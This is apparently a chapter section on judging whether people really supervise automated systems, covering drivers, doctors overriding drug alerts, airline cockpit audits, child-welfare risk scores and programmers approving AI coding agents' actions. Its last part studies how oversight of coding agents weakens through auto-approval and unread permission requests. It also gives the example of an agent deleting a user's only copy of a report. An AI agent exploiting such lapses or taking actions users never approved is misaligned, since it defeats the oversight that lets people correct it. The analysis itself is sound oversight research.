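Within a few weeks in the autumn, Tesla and RDW changed how fast the car may go and how it checks on its driver. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW treated the speed changes as minor and left its approval in place. That may be right for the approval, but a verdict on human control should name the software version, roads and users it covers, so that people can see when it no longer applies.

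After an update, the assessor may need to revise only part of her verdict. The lower speed margin mainly affects tracking, so she can repeat her checks on how the car behaves near the limit. Earlier warnings affect what drivers have to understand and whether they look up in time, so she should repeat the first-week measurements and compare them with those from a later month.

She also needs a way to detect unannounced changes. In the invented fleet, drivers missed an average of one needed intervention a month. If nothing changes and the misses are independent, the probability of four or more in a month is about 2%, so four misses are a good reason to review the recordings. But the chance of at least one such false alarm in a year is about 20%, so a bad month should start an inquiry rather than overturn the verdict by itself.

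The verdict should expire after a year even if nothing triggers a review. By then, some drivers will have sold their cars, others will have used the automation for far longer than anyone in the study, and the quiet street with the vans may have become a bus route.

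## Applying the method to clinics, flight decks, public services and AI agents

Doctors, pilots, child-welfare staff and programmers also supervise automated systems in their daily work. The six requirements for the commuter's car apply to these systems too, but few of the measures can be used unchanged. For example, a doctor who dismisses a computer's warning may be doing what her patient needs.

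### Doctors who override alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn her that it interacts with something the patient already takes. She can change the order or override the alert. Hospitals log both responses, so the override rate is easy to calculate, and it can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. A high override rate suggests neglect only if the alerts were right.

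*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers three years of drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, picked eight overrides at random from each, and judged whether each was appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a similar review of alerts about drugs and kidney function.

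| | Drug interactions | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Share overridden | 60% | 78% |
| Overrides reviewed | 496 | 289 |
| Reviewed overrides judged appropriate | 68% | 29% |

The override rates differ by only 18 percentage points. But if the reviewed overrides were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19 of every 100 interaction alerts and 55 of every 100 kidney alerts. These are rough estimates, particularly the first, because the reviewers looked only at the doctors who overrode alerts most often.

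The override rate alone, whether high or low, does not show how well doctors judge alerts. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 alerts, of which 90 are irrelevant to the patient. Doctors at the first clinic override those 90. Doctors at the second override only ten, so they change at least 80 prescriptions that were fine, yet the second clinic looks more careful in the log. Reviewers have to examine a sample of accepted alerts as well as overridden ones to see the difference.

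The reviews provide evidence on two conditions. An appropriate override usually means the software failed to respond to something that mattered about the patient, which counts against tracking. In the kidney study, most appropriate overrides involved a temporary drop or fluctuation in kidney function that had set off the alert. If a doctor is wrong to override, the problem may be her understanding or her ability to intervene, perhaps because she has seen dozens of useless alerts and now clicks past them all.

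Wrong overrides also appear to affect patients. In an intensive care study, Wong and colleagues found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones (included in Poly, Islam and colleagues' 2020 review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). According to the medical malpractice insurer CRICO, Wong and colleagues recommended suppressing alerts that doctors rightly override. A hospital that follows this advice will see its override rate fall even if its doctors supervise the software as before.

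The log can give a false picture of what doctors did. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert later entered the same order again, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, doctors overrode about 60% of 1,243 alerts. In 88% of those overrides, they selected a reason saying they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, and an assessor should check whether they did.

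Some alerts also reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert that was meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital but fired when an outpatient provider opened the patient's record. Dismissing that alert doesn't show how well anyone supervises the software. Watching people work helps to catch such cases. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards at an English hospital and interviewed prescribers afterwards. The prescribers they observed overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

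As with the drivers, an average can hide how differently a few people behave. Forty of the 584 prescribers in the kidney study triggered almost half the alerts, overriding 90.5% of them. The others overrode an average of 70%.

### Riding along on normal flights

Airlines, unlike carmakers, have a method for studying ordinary work. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a scheduled flight and records "threats", "errors" and how the crew handles both. Threats are complications from outside the crew, such as bad weather or a faulty aircraft part, and errors are the crew's own departures from what they intended or were supposed to do.

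Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) report in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* that the first audit of this kind took place at Continental Airlines in 1996. They argue that when threats and errors happen on normal flights, how crews manage them matters more than the fact that they happened.

The Flight Safety Foundation describes two audits at IranAir, the first covering 132 flights and the second 126. The airline spread the observations across its fleets roughly in proportion to their departures, with at least ten per fleet. In the first audit, crews faced threats on 73% of flights, and the average across all flights was 2.19. Half the threats arose before take-off. Observers recorded at least one crew error on 94% of flights, and as many as 20 on a single flight. The airline used the results to change some of its procedures and training.

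Accident reports could not have produced these figures, because most errors never lead to an accident. Other safety programmes miss them too. According to the American aviation regulator, the FAA, flight-data monitoring picks up flights that exceed set limits, while voluntary reporting picks up events that crews choose to report. An audit also records the flights that went well. If the first officer notices that the captain has entered the wrong altitude into the autopilot, and the captain corrects it ten seconds later, the observer may be the only person who records the error.

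This makes the audits most useful for assessing the ability to intervene. But the 94% figure, like a count of drivers' takeovers, is a poor measure of that ability. An assessor needs the share of errors that crews caught in time, and should calculate it separately for errors involving automation. She should also record who or what caught each error. If warning systems catch most of them, the overall share overstates the pilots' contribution.

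An observer can see a wrong setting, but often can't see what a pilot believes the autopilot will do next. In an audit described by the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), observers asked 23 of 30 crews four standard questions during the cruise, including about confusing features of the automation and differences between training and everyday flying. The answers can help assess whether crews meet the requirement to understand the system. The cruise is a sensible time to ask because the crew is still in the setting where any confusion arose.

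Pilots may behave better with an observer behind them. According to the FAA, employees may change their behaviour when an audit programme begins, but soon return to normal if the observers are their peers. Peers also know what to look for, but they may share the crew's blind spots, so an assessor could have someone from another airline observe a few flights. The assessor should also be cautious about before-and-after comparisons. The FAA reports a sizable improvement at Continental after its first audit, but without similar airlines for comparison, it's hard to say how much of that came from the audit.

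### When the risk score was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to produce a score from 1 to 20. A high score means the child is relatively likely to be reported again or placed in care outside the home. If the score for out-of-home care is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

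The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong information into the tool, for example by recording zeros where a family had a history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers would go along with bad scores, an experiment nobody could ethically have planned with real families. They compared the score workers saw with the one they should have seen across 11,802 reports.

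Workers did not always follow the wrong scores. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of reports if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose true score was higher, compared with 15% of the rest. Workers investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

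Workers seem to have used the scores without following them blindly. If they had simply ignored the tool, its errors would have made no difference, but they investigated a larger share of the reports that deserved the mandatory label once it was in use. The share rose from 58% before August 2016 to 71% afterwards, based on the county's calculation of what the earlier reports would have scored.

The study is good evidence on the ability and the authority to intervene. Workers could override the tool, although the label made this harder, and they could judge when to do so. They heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records directly, including facts that the tool had wrong. They had also done the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. An assessor could check this by comparing the two groups.

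The results are less reassuring for families whose scores were too high. Workers showed no clear tendency to investigate these families less, except among those with the highest scores. They seem to have been better at spotting risks the tool had missed than at clearing families it had wrongly flagged. An assessor who tested for only one kind of error would miss this difference, which matters because the two errors affect different people.

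The 57% also shouldn't be read as the share of mistaken labels that workers failed to notice. A corrected score of 17 still suggests high risk, and the call may have contained a good reason to investigate. The corrected score is only a better calculation of the same prediction, so agreement with it doesn't prove a worker made the right decision.

### Programmers who supervise AI agents

An AI coding agent writes software and takes actions on the programmer's computer, such as running commands and reading files. Many agents ask permission before they act, but the programmer can usually switch on automatic approval and interrupt if something goes wrong, much like supervising a car that drives itself instead of driving it.

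Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most data on how people use this choice. It analysed how supervision of Claude Code, the company's agent, varied with the number of sessions a person had completed.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
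| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users of AI agents have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which doesn't necessarily mean they have given up oversight. This is plausible, and it would be a more encouraging adaptation than the one researchers saw among drivers. But we can't tell from the data whether users interrupted when they needed to. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7% because the user had already received enough help.

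The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures on automatic approval cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. As in the studies of drivers, people who gave up early can't appear among the most experienced users.

Anthropic measured its own product and used its own model to classify why people interrupted. It acknowledges that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action, and that its findings may not hold for other companies' agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial outside check, using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's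 figure for newer users. They also objected to the agent's work after about 46% of turns, so counting only interruptions would miss most of their corrections.

The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic says Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The results may differ because programmers who publish their logs work differently from most customers, or because the two teams counted questions differently. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of data, an assessor shouldn't rely on the agent to say when it needs supervision.

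Users can object often and still miss important problems. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept, users objected about as often as in other sessions. But an automated scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of that code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code themselves. The tasks may also have differed, but users were evidently objecting to problems other than these weaknesses.

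In August 2026 Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click through without reading. It may be right, but the figure has the same weakness as an override rate. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default. The 97% also excludes the quarter of interactive sessions that began with permission checks bypassed.

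Users' own reports provide better evidence of careless approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% said so, and the difference could be due to chance. Reading the code doesn't protect against an action that leaves no trace in it, such as opening a file of passwords. These results are self-reported, but people have little reason to claim a bad habit they don't have.

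Knowing the risks didn't seem to make programmers review agents' actions more closely. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the other programmers. Wu and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing the risks still may not have caused the gap, but the result is a reason to doubt that warnings alone will fix the problem.

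The survey is also relevant to tracing, because only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Without a record, it may be impossible to establish later who approved an action that caused harm, or whether anyone did.

To assess tracking, it helps to ask which decisions people keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. As with a car, users can still have considerable control if the agent responds to their plans, so the assessor has to test whether it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, recommends separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. For example, a user who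 has allowed an agent to delete ten temporary files hasn't agreed to let it delete an eleventh file, which may be her only copy of a report.

### What differs from driving

The table compares the four settings with the commuter's car.

| Setting | Time to act | Does an error show? | Is the right answer ever known? | Who shares responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | Often seconds | Usually at once | Usually | Driver and maker |
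| Prescribing | Usually minutes | Perhaps days later | Often, after a review of the records | Doctors, pharmacists, nurses and the hospital |
| Flying | Seconds near the ground, longer in the cruise | Often, to the other pilot | Usually | Two pilots, controllers and the airline |
| Call screening | Long enough to check records | Perhaps never | Rarely, if nobody investigates | Call worker, supervisor and investigator |
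| Coding agents | Until approval, or while the agent runs | Sometimes months later | Partly, through tests | User, colleagues and the agent's maker |

Reaction time is a good measure when a driver has two seconds to avoid a cyclist. It is much less useful when a doctor has several minutes, since a quick override may come from a reflex or from knowing the patient well. The assessor should instead measure whether people looked at the relevant information, such as the kidney test or the family's records, before they decided. For a coding agent, the time limit depends on whether the user can undo the action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample of agents were irreversible. A random sample of 1,000 actions would contain about eight of these, so the assessor should sample them separately and check how many the user read before approving.

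A driver can see a car drifting towards a lorry, but a security weakness or an underestimated risk score may look normal. The assessor therefore has to find errors independently of what people noticed, for example by scanning the code or recalculating old scores from corrected records. She can do this only if the organisation keeps both the information that went into each recommendation and the recommendation that staff saw. She can also plant errors in a training copy of the system, but not in a real child's live file.

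An assessor can't calculate a miss rate like the commuter's when nobody learns the right answer. Allegheny County finds out far more about the families it investigates than about those it doesn't, so counting errors only among investigated families would overlook every child whom a worker wrongly left out. The assessor could ask experienced staff to judge a random sample of cases from both groups without seeing the score or the original decision, and report how often they agree with one another. She can also test whether decisions change when an important fact changes, as the tracking condition requires. Neither method shows who was right about a particular family.

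Having several people check the same decision can make a system safer, but it can also lead each of them to assume that somebody else is checking. Doctors who overrode the blood-pressure alerts often commented that the matter was another doctor's responsibility. Suppose a call worker misses 20% of the tool's errors and her supervisor, on her own, would also miss 20%. Only 4% get past both of them if their misses are independent, but 20% do if the supervisor approves whatever the worker sends her. The assessor should follow each error through everyone who could have stopped it and calculate how many got past them all. She should also ask each person separately who they thought was responsible for catching the error.
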